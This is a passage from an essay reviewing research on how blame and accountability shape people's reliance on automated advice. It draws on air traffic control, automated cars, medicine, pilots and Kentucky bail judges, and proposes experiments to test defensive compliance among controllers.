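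### When human and machine are both wrong

The rejected advice may also have been bad. Suppose the software proposes that aircraft A descend towards a third aircraft, and the controller rejects this but chooses too small a turn. Both the advisory and the turn are wrong, and following the advisory would have been no better.

Research on cars suggests that people would still blame the human more. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to divide blame for a pedestrian's death between a human and an automated driver who shared control of a car. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both did, they blamed the machine less. Under the proposal to apply the extra penalty only when a replay shows that the advisory would have worked, investigators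 would therefore have to make a distinction that the public may not.

Following the automation does not guarantee protection from blame either. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid a crash, but still blamed the driver more than the vehicle or its manufacturer. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, and makes it less likely that following an advisory would greatly reduce a controller's blame.

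The evidence from real disputes is still anecdotal. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a person released on low bail committed a lethal crime. One of the critics' complaints was that the bail had been "not consistent with" the risk assessment. In medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. The review recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an algorithm's advice.

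### Making people accountable for their decisions

Some professionals expect to be blamed for disagreeing with software. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about the legal risk of departing from an AI's recommendation. One of them thought that a psychiatrist who just trusted the machine would be at fault if a patient died. These worries don't show what the doctors would do in practice.

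Experiments on accountability have mostly tested whether it reduces automation bias. Linda Skitka's NASA report *Automation* shows how large the bias can be without accountability. Students using a monitoring aid in a simulated flight task missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed almost none. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that their other instruments were always accurate.

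Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made students accountable for different aspects of their work. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had earlier reported a benefit among people who felt accountable.

A different task gave a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

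Professionals responded differently when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights for *Automation Bias*. Accountability imposed by the researchers had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But the researchers made this comparison after the event, and careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The imposed accountability may have added little because pilots already answer for their decisions every working day. The same could be true of controllers, whose radio calls and radar displays are already recorded.

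Having to explain a decision does not always improve it. In two experiments by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017), participants had to justify their judgements on randomly chosen trials. Their accuracy and the way they reached their answers did not change, but they were less confident. A controller who became less confident but no more accurate might defer to the software more often without good reason.

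In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources alongside an AI agent. The half who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the agent. That suggests accountability can make people more cooperative with a machine, though not necessarily better at spotting its mistakes. Wilkins notes in a thesis on the subject that little research covers accountability between people and automation.

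### Why the reason for blame matters

The effect of accountability probably depends on what people have to answer for. Suppose following one advisory in 20 would lead to a loss of separation, and the controller would always find the problem by checking. If the controller receives 100 points of blame for each loss, following advisories unchecked leads to an average of five points per advisory. Checking avoids that blame, so the controller has a reason to check whenever there is time.

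If the employer blames controllers only for losses that follow an override, a controller can avoid blame by accepting every advisory. Checking an advisory can then only give the controller a reason to override it and risk blame. Following advice mainly to avoid blame for rejecting it is called defensive compliance.

Holding controllers accountable for their reasoning should encourage them to check advisories, provided that reviewers ask why they accepted an advisory as well as why they rejected one. "The software proposed it" is then no longer an adequate answer. If reviewers ask only about rejections, having to explain gives controllers another reason not to disagree with the software.

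The experiments with students give some support to the idea that accountability for accuracy improves checking, but the results for pilots and for people who had to justify their judgements limit how far it applies. None of these experiments made people accountable specifically for rejecting advice, so they did not test defensive compliance, although radiologists report the pressure that could cause it. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote the follow-up study on brain scans, told Penn State that biases discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI because being wrong would count against them. He expected this to lead to unnecessary tests for patients.

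### Judges who received a recommendation

The best evidence from real decisions comes from courts. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) analysed about 131,000 criminal cases in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013. A court officer described the case to a judge by telephone within a day of the arrest, and the judge set bail within a few minutes. A scoring tool rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high.

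In June 2011, a new law introduced a recommendation to release defendants at low or moderate risk without payment. Judges could reject it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The risk assessment tool calculated risk as before, so the recommendation told judges who already used its ratings nothing new about the defendant. If recommendations affected judges only by informing them, these judges should not have changed their decisions.

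But releases without payment rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent, among low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation. The law also required judges to consider the risk ratings, so part of the rise may have come from judges who had not used them before. Albright estimates that judges had already considered the ratings in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants just below the high-risk threshold, or about five or six percentage points from a base of 16 per cent.

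Albright argues that a recommendation lets the judge share the blame. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a penalty for going against advice to jail a defendant lowered the highest risk at which a judge would release them. In Albright's account, advice to release raises that limit by reducing the blame for a release that goes wrong, so the judge becomes more lenient without changing any estimate of risk.

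This evidence is indirect because Albright observed decisions, not blame. Judges may also have respected the legislature's wishes or wanted to avoid giving a reason. In the shorter summary of the paper, Albright more cautiously finds the recommendations consistent with "changing the cost of certain decisions". Adding 15 points to the original 31 per cent gives 46 per cent, which suggests that judges still rejected the recommendation in more than half of the cases it covered.

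Following automated advice more often does not necessarily make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Discouraging those judges from overriding it could have improved their accuracy. No comparable figure exists for controllers, and in simulations they often replaced a sound advisory with another safe solution.

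### How far the results apply to controllers

Colleagues, supervisors and investigators judge most losses of separation, so the findings on German doctors are a better guide than those on mock jurors. Colleagues may also know a tool's weaknesses, and could react like the participants who learned the AI's error rate. Supervisors have another interest, since their organisation may have paid for the tool and may want controllers to use it.

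Time pressure could change the results in either direction. The imaginary oncologist had no deadline, and Tacconelli and colleagues acknowledge that people might judge a more urgent case differently. People might forgive a controller who had 30 seconds to decide. But the research on partly automated cars suggests that people can recognise that someone lacked control and still hold them responsible.

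A hurried controller also has little time to think about blame. Kentucky's judges decided in a few minutes, which is comparable to the eight minutes available for A and B at the start but longer than the last half-minute before a loss of separation. In an emergency, expected blame could affect decisions only through habits that controllers had formed earlier, perhaps after seeing how managers treated a colleague. Researchers who announce a penalty on the day of an experiment would miss this effect.

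Because radar and radio are recorded, a controller's case is more like these experiments than like a real malpractice trial. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the treatment had undoubtedly caused the harm, whereas opposing experts in court might dispute it. The recordings establish where the aircraft were and what the controller said. A replay can also suggest what would have happened if the controller had followed the advisory. The dose experiments did not vary what participants knew about the alternative, so participants could only infer from the harm that the other dose might have been better.

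These studies of blame also describe serious harm, such as brain damage or a pedestrian's death. People may assign less blame after an ordinary loss of separation, and an override may add less to it. It would be risky to estimate a controller's chance of losing a licence from a difference in ratings on a seven-point scale.

### The missing study of controllers

A direct test of blame would show working controllers, supervisors and investigators the same radar recording. In every version, the controller tells aircraft A to descend, its pilot sets the wrong level, and A loses separation from aircraft B. The software would propose the descent in one version, a right turn in another, and nothing in a third. Because the controller's instruction and the result stay the same, any difference in blame must come from the advice. Half of the participants who see the controller reject the turn would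 be told that a replay using the turn kept the aircraft apart, and the other half would be told that it did not.

The reviewers would rate the controller and choose a response, from no action to removal from duty. If average ratings for following and overriding the advisory really differed by half a point, about the average gap among the German doctors, researchers would need roughly 140 reviewers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the two results of the replay would require more reviewers.

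A second experiment would test whether expected blame changes decisions. Controllers would spend several weeks in a simulator with mostly sound advisories and a few bad ones. For one group, managers would review every loss of separation. For a second, they would review only losses that followed an override. For a third, they would review the reasoning behind a random sample of acceptances and overrides without knowing the results. The researchers would record how often controllers checked the traffic, how long they took and how many aircraft lost separation.

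Researchers would also need to count rejections of good and bad advisories separately. If controllers who faced review only after an override followed more bad advisories than the other groups, the review would be causing defensive compliance. If they rejected fewer good advisories than the other groups but just as many bad ones, it would have improved their judgement.
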